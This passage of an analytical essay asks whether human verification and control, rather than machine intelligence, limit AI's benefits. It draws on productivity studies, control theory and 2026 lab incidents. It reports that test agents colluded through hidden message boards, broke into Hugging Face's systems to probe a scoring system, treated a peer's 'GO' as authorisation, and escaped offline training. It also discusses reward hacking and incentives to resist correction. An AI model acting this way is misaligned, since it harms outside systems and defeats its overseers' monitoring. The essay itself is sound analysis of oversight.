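Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

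He and colleagues conclude that human attention became the bottleneck. Attention did become scarce relative to the amount of code, but the company still merged twice as much per developer. It did this by using AI reviewers and, late in the period, by letting some changes through without a person's approval. This is close to Catalini and colleagues' prediction that firms short of checkers will check less rather than produce less.

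The amount of human review increased, even though it covered a smaller share of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. If the percentages applied to those totals, the number with a written comment from a person rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from about 11 to 99.

The extra unreviewed code didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged was roughly flat, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. There are at least three possible explanations. The reviews people stopped doing may not have been catching much, the AI reviewers may have caught the same errors, or the errors may not have shown up yet. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss security incidents, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. Catalini and colleagues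 worry most about this kind of slow damage, so the figures are some evidence against a sudden failure but little evidence against their theory.

The size of AI's effect on output is also uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and the whole company was changing at the same time. When He and colleagues allowed for anything that affected all developers in the same month, their main estimate was an increase to 1.46 times, and some other methods gave smaller effects. Developers are unlikely to have split their work into more pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The study covered only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and was unusually enthusiastic about the tools.

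Doing the work may not become nearly free, because firms may spend more on a tool as it becomes more useful, even if each unit of computing gets cheaper. Average monthly spending on Claude Code, one of the company's AI tools, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request by the end. Some of the increase came from developers switching from another tool, and $19 is still very little compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

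Evidence on human review in open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the projects of 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as before coding agents arrived. The median gap in review rates between these and pull requests with signs of AI use was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared after weighting by contributor. This suggests that the gap depended more on who submitted the code than on whether AI helped write it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people running many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026), which studied a different sample, found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review.

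### From written code to released software

If checking or some other human task limits production, AI should increase output at the early stages much more than at the final ones. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared what the two did next.

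Their main measure of coding activity was the number of commits (saved sets of changes). A release is a finished version that the developer makes available to users. The effects below add up from one row to the next, because developers who adopt newer tools usually keep the older ones.

| Tools | Increase in commits | Increase in releases |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | about 40% | 10% |
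| Autocomplete, plus agents that the developer supervises | about 140% | about 30% |
| Both of these, plus agents that work alone | about 180% | not calculated |

The fair comparison is between 140% and 30%, which is still a large difference. People often compare the 180% with the 30%, but these figures cover different tools. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for MIT's business school, Eastwood explains that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents can't release software directly.

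Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If a stage depended equally on code from the previous stage and on human effort, doubling the code alone would raise the stage's output by about 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only about 26%.

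This is good evidence that something after coding limits how much software developers release, but it doesn't show that checking is the limit. The human effort in the model also includes design, testing, coordination and deciding what to build. The model assumes that AI output is useless until a person has reviewed it, so we can't use its estimates to test whether review is necessary. The software company that He and colleagues studied merged plenty of code without human review.

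Some of the bottlenecks may be shortages of intelligence. Demirer told Eastwood that some consist of "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people have to do because AI isn't good at them. A more capable agent would remove those bottlenecks without any more checking. The number of releases may also be a poor measure of output, since a developer who writes twice as much code could put twice as many improvements into each release.

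Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The new apps may have been poor, people may not have found them yet, or there may be a limit to how many apps people want. More checking might help with poor apps, but it wouldn't increase the time people have to use them.

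### Whether machines can do the checking

The argument depends on people doing the checking. If machines can do it, checking will get cheaper along with everything else, and the shortage may disappear.

This can work well in mathematics. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The checker can be a small program that people have examined carefully, so they don't need to trust or understand the much larger model that wrote the proof. For example, OpenAI's Astra put another model's proposed Navier–Stokes proof into formal language. Catalini and colleagues call cases like this "easy verification", because checking an answer takes far less work than finding out how the machine reached it.

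Even then, people must check that the formal statement matches what they wanted to prove. Suppose a bank wants a proof that its software never loses customers' money, but the formal statement requires only that no balance fall below zero. A program that emptied every account would satisfy that statement, so the proof would be correct even though customers lost their money.

Most work has no formal test. Suppose an agent advises a bakery to open a second shop in Leeds. A program can check the arithmetic, but it can't prove that the shop will succeed. If the shop fails after two years, the owner still won't know whether another street would have been better. Software is somewhere in between, because tests can run in seconds but catch only the problems that somebody thought to test for.

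Catalini and colleagues accept that machines can do some checking. But in their model, once a check becomes measurable, as when a program has to pass a fixed test, it counts as execution and no longer as human verification. The remaining checks depend on people by definition, because the model has already excluded those that machines can do. This definition doesn't establish how much checking remains, which is the important question.

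For work without a formal test, a firm could use one AI system to check another. Catalini and colleagues think this creates false confidence, because systems with similar designs and training tend to miss the same errors. If an agent's work contains a plausible falsehood about tax law, a checker trained on the same documents may not catch it. In their model, AI checking makes more work appear verified but also makes agents drift further from what people want. They assume this harm is large but don't measure it.

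The earlier illustration shows why its size matters. An AI check costs 1 in this version, and everything else is the same.

| Check | Share of errors caught | Average value to society |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 98 − 60 = 38 |
| Person, at a cost of 30 | 100% | 98 − 30 = 68 |
| AI with few shared blind spots | 90% | 98 − 1 − 6 = 91 |
| AI with many shared blind spots | 50% | 98 − 1 − 30 = 67 |

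Here, even an AI checker that misses half the errors is nearly as good as a perfect human checker, because it is so cheap. Shared blind spots alone therefore don't show that AI checking is a mistake. The firm would choose it too, since it would get 87 per piece instead of 78.

The danger comes from not knowing how many errors the checker misses. Suppose the firm tests it on errors its own staff planted and finds that it catches 90%, when it catches only 50% of the errors the agent actually makes. Society then gets 67 per piece instead of the expected 91. But if the test result leads the firm to use the agent for work where each error does 10,000 of damage, the firm would expect each piece to be worth 77 to society, when its real value is −3. With a human check, it would still have been worth 68.

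Researchers could measure this by having AI systems from several developers check the same work and comparing the errors they miss with those people miss. If different systems missed different errors, using several would solve much of the problem. If nearly all the systems missed the same errors, firms would still need people for the work where those errors do the most damage.

### What it costs to monitor agents

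Firms also have to watch what agents do while they work, because an agent can produce a perfect report after copying customers' data to the wrong place. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a Meta agent that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anybody caught it.

They describe three costs, using the example of a bank whose AI agents sign up new customers. The bank has to store a record of what the agents do, though recording every reasoning step and tool use would be impractical. It has to run software that looks for signs of trouble in real time. When that software raises an alarm, somebody has to decide whether the agent made a reasonable judgement or, for example, discriminated against a customer.

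The cost of checking software can fall quickly. Anthropic's filters for detecting forbidden outputs once added 23% to the cost of running a model. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and the expensive analysis only on the small share that looked suspicious. For a bank that spent $1 million a year on running its agents, this would reduce the cost of filtering from $230,000 to about $10,000. This counts against the idea that the cost of checking can't fall, although a filter for forbidden outputs doesn't check whether the agents' work is right.

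The cost of human judgement is harder to reduce. Suppose the bank's agents take 100,000 actions a day and the software flags 1% of them. If each flagged action takes 10 minutes to investigate, the bank needs about 21 people working eight-hour days. If the number of actions grows tenfold and nothing else changes, it needs about 210. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that security analysts already face thousands of alarms a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones.

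Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that firms monitor agents according to how much harm each could do, so that an agent checking loan applications gets much more attention than one summarising meetings. Another way to save money is to limit what agents can do, such as by running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the bank's real systems. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that such limits matter, but object that they protect only against failures somebody has predicted. Their own proposal has the same problem to some extent, since a firm has to predict which agents could do serious harm before deciding which to watch closely.

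## The argument that control weakens as capability grows

According to an older argument, people become less able to direct and stop machines as the machines become more capable. A firm can usually pay for more checking or monitoring, but if the argument is right, that won't be enough.

### From Wiener to "Control Inversion"

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that machines must stay under their makers' control because they can only produce what their makers put into them. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from play and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

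Wiener thought that machines could escape control by being faster than people, even if they were no cleverer. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory that ran automatically at maximum output might go bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. If people can't interfere in time, Wiener wrote, they should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Slave owners had wanted slaves to be both clever and obedient, and Wiener saw a conflict between the two. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", he wrote, and he expected the same of machines.

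The British mathematician I. J. Good expected machines to start designing better machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) thought this could lead to utopia or to human extermination, and that it was important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In a better-known passage, Good (1966) called the first "ultraintelligent" machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough" to explain how people could keep it under control. He hoped the machine's intelligence would help people control it, but his condition means they would need some control to begin with.

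More recent writers disagree about whether people can keep control of advanced AI. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that they can if they stop giving machines fixed objectives. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and several others warned in 2024 that humanity could "irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems", as quoted in Timothy B. Lee's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI. Roman Yampolskiy goes further in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), claiming that less intelligent agents "can't permanently control more intelligent agents". He wants every path to advanced AI to have an "undo" button, but says some of the paths people are considering don't have one.

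Aguirre makes the most detailed case in his essay "Control Inversion", arguing that superintelligent agents would take power away from people instead of giving them more. By control he means that people can understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He thinks this is "essentially unattainable" for superintelligence. He allows that people might achieve such control with formally verified systems whose abilities they expanded very gradually, but says developers would have to reverse nearly all their current priorities.

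These writers emphasise different things, but their arguments fit together:

1. Capable systems act faster, and in more complicated ways, than people can follow.
2. Systems that pursue goals have reason to avoid correction.
3. Competition pushes firms and states to hand over decisions to these systems.
4. Each gain in capability therefore leaves people with less control.

People might get better at controlling machines at the same time, so the conclusion needs a further premise that the effects described in the first three premises outweigh any such improvement.

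### Speed and complexity

Aguirre asks readers to imagine a chief executive who experiences time at 1/50th the speed of her fast-growing company. A half-hour meeting would last 25 hours for the company, and during her five-day week the company would do 250 days' work, about a year's worth. Even if her staff were completely loyal, most of the decisions they brought her would be out of date before she had read them. This is partly why Aguirre thinks control over even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would be impossible or meaningless.

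People also need to know when to use an off switch. Wiener compares people who don't know this to patients with ataxia, who have working muscles but can't stand up because they can't sense the position of their bodies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents may interact with other agents at superhuman speed, and that emergency switches and rollbacks may not help if an agent's actions are irreversible.

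In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that superhuman speed is irrelevant to most work. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automated tools for the parts that require speed, while people keep control of the whole system.

Suppose an agent makes one payment of up to $100 every minute, and its owner takes an hour to notice that something is wrong. She can lose up to $6,000. If the agent works 50 times as fast, she can lose up to $300,000. But if her bank refuses to pay out more than $1,000 a day, she can lose only $1,000 that day at either speed, even though she still takes an hour to notice.

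The drawback of such a limit is that the faster agent can't make more payments than the slower one. It also works best for things that are easy to count, such as money. Nobody can write an equally clear limit that stops an agent from starting a project its owner will regret. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends limits on permissions but warns that they have to keep working when conditions change. So speed alone doesn't remove control. The premise is strongest for complicated work whose harms nobody can list in advance.

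### Reasons to avoid correction

Russell's standard example is a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. *The Veto Variable* (2026) generalises the point, which it credits to Steve Omohundro and Bostrom. If an agent has a settled goal, and somebody has the power to stop it or change that goal, then other things being equal the agent gains from making them less likely to use that power, even if it doesn't want to harm anyone.

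The paper makes an exception for cases in which being overruled would teach the agent whether its goal is right or how to pursue it. Russell's remedy relies on this exception. He proposes making machines uncertain about what people want, so that the machines have a reason to let people correct them.

Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw away a pile of papers. If its owner wants them gone, throwing them away is worth 10. If she doesn't, it is worth −10. Leaving them alone is worth 0 either way. The robot can act by itself, or it can announce its plan and let her stop it.

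| | Value of acting alone | Value of letting her decide |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is 60% sure, and she never makes a mistake | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 |
| The robot is 95% sure, and she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time | 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 | 8.55 − 0.05 = 8.5 |

The robot does better by leaving her in charge in the first case and by ignoring her in the second. With these payoffs, it gains from letting her decide only while it is less likely than she is to be right. So the incentive to accept correction disappears as machines become better than people at judging what people want. That matters less if a machine really is that good, since it will rarely need correcting, but an overconfident machine has the same incentive to ignore correction.

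LeCun is confident that designers can avoid the problem. He wants to replace language models with what he calls objective-driven AI, which would plan each action by searching for one that satisfies its built-in objectives. Some of these objectives would be guardrails, which he thinks the system could not disregard because all it does is look for actions that satisfy its objectives. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and points out that the people who seek power are not usually the cleverest.

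LeCun's point about domination doesn't answer Russell, whose coffee robot has no desire to dominate anyone. His guardrails might, but they are also purposes people put into the machine, so Wiener's warning applies to them. It is fairly easy to specify that a robot mustn't swing its arms while holding a knife near people, but much harder to specify that a financial agent mustn't act against its client's interests, because the system has to predict what those interests are. *The Veto Variable* also points out that even a perfectly specified goal of protecting human welfare leaves an agent with an incentive to make people less likely to overrule it, since it can do that without hurting anybody. LeCun could add a guardrail that requires the system to stay correctable. That would defeat this premise if it worked, but nobody has shown that it works in a highly capable system.

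Another reason to doubt this premise is that, as *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out, an AI system would rationally try to take over only if it had a realistic chance of success. The same applies to lesser kinds of resistance. A system with few permissions and close supervision has little to gain from resisting and might lose what it has. But this reassurance weakens as systems become more capable and gain more access, which supports the view that control gets harder over time.

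### Competition

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors expected that once AI became faster and cheaper than human workers, organisations "might be forced" to use it widely and cut back on human checking, or lose to rivals that did. *Automating supervision of AI delegates* likewise gives competitive advantage as the main reason people might build highly autonomous AI despite the risks. Aguirre fears financial markets that move too fast for anyone to understand, and arms races between states.

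People could lose control even if every AI system obeyed its instructions. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* reasons that people will no longer control the future if AI systems make most decisions, whether because they think better, cost less or work faster. The page also gives the main counterargument, which is that people don't usually lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many decisions for them. For example, a navigation app chooses the route, but the driver still chooses where to go. The counterargument is weaker if machines also choose the goals, as they might if they managed companies.

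Narayanan and Kapoor agree that companies often race to cut safety, as in steamboats, mining and meatpacking, but say that these races end once regulators make companies bear the costs of poor safety. They also argue that safety can help a company win. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence after a more aggressive approach and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. These examples are encouraging, but they are few, and they come from an industry in which the public hears about crashes immediately, whereas a company whose agents give slightly bad pension advice might prosper for decades.

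A firm that bears only part of the damage it causes may skip checks that would benefit society. Regulators can correct this within a country, but no regulator has the same power over rival states. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis.

Lee thinks generals can keep control. In a reply to a reader at Understanding AI, he says that machines will make more of the tactical decisions, as Waymo's cars already do on the road, while people decide which part of the battlefield to enter and what kinds of targets to attack. A reader objected that he assumed a limit to how intelligent AI could become. If machines became better at strategy too, a general who overruled them might tend to lose. The premise about competition is therefore strongest for armies and weakest for industries with strict safety rules.

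### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to the step from capability to loss of control. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and say that people lose control only if capable systems acquire a lot of it. Many alignment researchers assume that very capable systems will become powerful, and try to make sure the systems use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from becoming powerful. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

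They argue that many limits on AI are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. If a bank refuses to pay out more than $1,000 a day, a cleverer agent still faces the same limit. They also doubt that AI will be more intelligent than people who use AI. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools, and AI is one of those tools.

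A capable system could still gain power if it could persuade the bank's staff to raise the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They discount an experiment in which models tried to persuade people to give up a £20 bonus, because the money went to charity and people often donate willingly. The criticism is fair, but a supervisor who approves a dangerous plan usually thinks it is a good one. So even if the prediction comes true, it wouldn't rule out the kind of persuasion that matters most for control.

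Limits also reduce what an agent can do for its owner. Someone who hires an agent to run a shop has to give it some power over money, stock and customers. Rivals can gain an advantage by giving their agents more power, so the argument about competition applies again.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to respond by spending much more of their working time on control. Most jobs once consisted of manual labour, but many factory workers now monitor machines, check quality and deal with breakdowns. They predict a similar change in mental work, with people specifying what they want from AI and overseeing the results. Some evidence suggests this has started. The MIT Industrial Performance Center (2026) found that organisations using generative AI increasingly ask professional and technical workers to supervise processes they used to carry out. It adds that supervisory jobs vary widely in quality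 and pay.

*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* objects to the comparison with factories. When machines replaced physical labor, people could turn to mental work, but it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced that too. Supervision is mental work, and AI reviewers have already taken over some of it in software.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is right, control could still be scarcer than intelligence. Firms would be paying large numbers of people to supply control because they needed more of it than machines could provide. The forecast contradicts only the stronger claim that no amount of human work could supply enough control.

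### Whether machines are easier to control than people

Lee argues that supervising an AI agent isn't a new kind of problem. Employees may also pursue their own goals at an employer's expense, and organisations have learned to deal with this well enough that most people feel comfortable hiring.

When Lee tried Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, it asked permission before doing anything risky. He often didn't understand the requests, got tired of them and gave it blanket permission for many commands. He admits that this is the dilemma Bengio and Hinton described. But Claude Code could open files only in the folder where it was working, which protected him without requiring his attention. Some other agents run in separate virtual machines. A company can then treat an agent's code like a human programmer's, by testing it, having an experienced developer review it, releasing it to 1% of users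 and rolling it back if something goes wrong.

Some of these methods work better on machines. An employee's access is hard to restrict tightly because most employees do many different tasks in a week. But a company can create a new copy of an AI agent for each task, with only the access that task requires, and delete the copy if the work is bad. This leads to the stronger argument that AI systems are easier to control than people because developers can copy, inspect and reset them.

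Copying makes thorough testing possible. Suppose an agent would steal in 1 out of every 200 situations of a certain kind. A single trial would have a 0.5% chance of catching it, but 1,000 independent trials would have a chance of more than 99%. No employer could test a job applicant that many times. But the calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as at work, and "Control Inversion" cites signs of strategic deception in existing systems. Copies also share faults, so a weakness in one is probably in all of them.

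Developers can read every number in a model, but Aguirre says that we understand these numbers little better than we would understand thoughts by looking inside a brain. A reader commenting on *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* goes further, claiming that people could have no direct insight into the mental processes of any being more intelligent than themselves. Even if that is right, people can sometimes supervise what they don't understand. A beginner who can't follow a grandmaster's plans can still spot an illegal move. How well a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system depends on the gap in ability between them and on how easy the task is to check.

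Resetting an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which examined cases in which agents failed their users, found that people can undo an action only if somebody designed it to preserve what is needed to reverse it. In one case, a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. Users who regained control of an agent generally did so from outside the interaction, for example through an administrator, a second device or the police. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for limits outside the system, but it also suggests that ordinary users often lack access to these limits. Sandboxes can also fail, as several incidents in 2026 showed.

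So machines are easier to control than people in some ways, at least while their makers can contain them and test them realistically. Lee claims only that delegating work to agents needn't lead to an AI takeover, not that nobody will be harmed.

### Control by the owners and control by everyone else

The people who run a model can copy, inspect and reset it, but a customer who uses it through a website can't, and neither can someone whose loan application it rejects. If these powers make control plentiful, they do so only for the model's owners, and control is still scarce for everyone else.

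The owners' control over AI might even reduce the control other people have. A government that wants to rig an election has so far needed thousands of officials, police officers and clerks, some of whom may refuse or talk to a journalist. If obedient AI agents could do the same work, it would need far fewer people. This is Gubrud's old worry about machines that carry out orders without resistance, applied to civilian life.

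*The Intelligence Curse* makes an economic version of the argument. If capital, resources and control over AI become far more important than human workers, powerful people will have less reason to look after everyone else, and most of humanity could lose its influence, gradually or suddenly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend decentralisation partly because they also worry about concentrated power.

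Aguirre thinks the owners' advantage would be short-lived, because the first group to build superintelligence "would not control or possess it for long if at all". This conflicts with the fear of a human takeover, which depends on the owners being able to control what they build. But a few owners might first use controllable systems to gain power over everyone else, then lose it to more capable systems that they couldn't control.

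Spreading the technology more widely would reduce concentration, but it makes control scarce in another way. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it up, so anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. In 2026, RAND, an American research organisation, published an essay arguing that governments pay too much attention to a handful of leading laboratories. The essay says that millions of agents, and both open-weight and proprietary models, are already widespread and "largely uncontrolled".

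A widely copied model has no single controller. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model that runs only on its own computers can fix it for every customer at once. If people have downloaded 100,000 copies, the company can publish a fix but can't make anyone install it. Each owner may have good control over one copy, but nobody can stop all the copies. Giving more people control of AI can therefore make it harder for society to correct AI as a whole.

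### Intelligence without agency

Bengio has proposed a way to keep much of the benefit of advanced AI without building agents. His "Scientist AI" would be designed to understand the world rather than change it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. For example, it could estimate the chance that a new drug would damage the liver, without having any goal that depended on whether doctors prescribed the drug. People could also use it to estimate the risk that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that risk was too high.

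Bengio's proposal mainly addresses the premise about avoiding correction, because a system without goals in the world has no reason to resist being switched off. Bengio agrees with pessimists such as Aguirre and Yampolskiy that people don't know how to control highly capable agents, and that making the agents more intelligent won't solve this. He also agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that capability doesn't have to bring power. If he is right, the danger comes from combining intelligence with goals and the ability to act.

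Others have made similar suggestions. A forum post, *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI*, says that people should "ultimately supply the volition", and that AI could probably transform the world without being an agent. Aguirre wants developers to build "Tool AI", which may be very capable but doesn't combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would allow some autonomy if developers could guarantee its limits, by which he means giving a probability of failure and a good reason to believe it. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost".

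It may be hard to keep such a system from becoming part of an agent. A user could ask it which action would be most likely to achieve some goal, write a short program to carry out the answer, and repeat. The system would still have no goals, but the combination would behave as if it had them. Competition would give people a reason to do this, since waiting for a person to act on each answer is slower. Bengio's proposal would therefore also need rules about what people could build around the system, and a way to enforce them on companies and governments that expected to gain from agents.

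## What held back the strongest AI systems in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped training its best models in 2026 because of what its agents had done, and it shelved a new model that didn't reliably stay within its instructions. These events are some of the best evidence for the claim that control is scarcer than intelligence. But other things also limited what people got from AI that year. Agents still made mistakes, computing power was expensive, and most American firms didn't use AI.

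We can find the binding constraint by asking what companies would have released, built or used if each of these limits had been looser. Suppose a company holds back a model in October because it doesn't follow instructions reliably, but the computers to run it won't be ready until December. A more reliable model wouldn't reach customers before December either, so control isn't the binding constraint that autumn.

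### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on how well they could exploit software flaws broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why.

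OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

Each agent had to break into a particular program and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out the flags without breaking into the programs. But they believed the scoring system would also check how they had got the flags, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version didn't make this check, so the attack gained them nothing.

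Many of the agents could tell that they were going beyond their task. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but that it still needed a solution. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated that message as authorisation. These two cases fit Bostrom's point that an agent can understand a limit without firmly aiming to respect it. Some agents refused to take part. Training may have made things worse, since OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, and that the training had then rewarded it.

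OpenAI failed to keep the agents to their tasks or to find out what they were doing. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The staff who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. They repaired the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's security software raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or didn't act on.

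OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented the attack, but it used them on its products and not on these tests. It later found that giving a model the instructions and surrounding software of ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it. OpenAI also says its software for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is for the version in use by late August, so it may overstate what the July version would have done.

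OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which is roughly what Srikumar and Nguyen recommend. This approach depends on judging correctly which agents could do serious harm, and OpenAI misjudged. It knew how to monitor agents but wasn't monitoring the right ones. That is still a shortage of control, but a company can fix it faster than one caused by not knowing how to monitor at all.

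OpenAI chose the dates that METR's account covers and could remove anything that wasn't public, although METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also acknowledge that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

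### The pauses in training

After the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its best models in research settings where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the pause.

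Besides the intrusion, the other reason was Astra, a model that OpenAI hadn't yet released and that had played no part in the intrusion. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the level it calls Critical. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if it felt that "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". This is close to saying that control is growing more slowly than intelligence, but as the example of the drafts and checks showed, that needn't mean control is already too scarce.

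Control was scarce enough to delay Astra. OpenAI says it held up parts of the model's development and release over several weeks, and it released Astra on 3 September. If stronger safeguards had already been in place, customers would probably have had the model earlier, though OpenAI doesn't say by how much.

The new safeguards also increased the computing power needed for the work that continued. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A laboratory with 120 computers that had been using all of them to run agents would therefore need 20 of them to monitor the other 100, and would lose a sixth of its agents' work. A shortage of control can thus look like a shortage of computing power, and buying more computers would relieve both.

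Anthropic took a different position in public. According to Axios, it said in mid-August that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks. The two statements are compatible because a company can stop the riskiest part of its training and continue the rest. But OpenAI also continued much of its work, so the two companies' actions differed less than their public positions suggested. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after its disclosure.

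OpenAI's second pause began after an agent in a training run got onto the internet on 20 September and used a public chatbot, although OpenAI had designed it to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In July, OpenAI's alarm came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face. The company had evidently become much quicker at detecting what its agents were doing, even if it still couldn't always keep them within their limits. Under a rule it announced in August, staff who receive one of the most serious alarms should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Either this alarm had a lower rating or staff took longer than the rule allows.

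OpenAI then stopped all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had better protection. It resumed on 1 October. According to the company's explanation, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had used its own agents to attack its barriers, and they had found previously unknown flaws and several ways out, which it then closed. OpenAI says in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, that it used its strongest models for this. Greater capability therefore helped OpenAI control its models, although it was also the reason the barriers had to be so strong.

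The end of the pause shows that OpenAI thought its safeguards were good enough, but outsiders had less evidence to judge them by. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had found several other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

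The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and other companies didn't stop during that time. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. So the pauses slowed OpenAI's strongest models, but customers as a whole still got better ones.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

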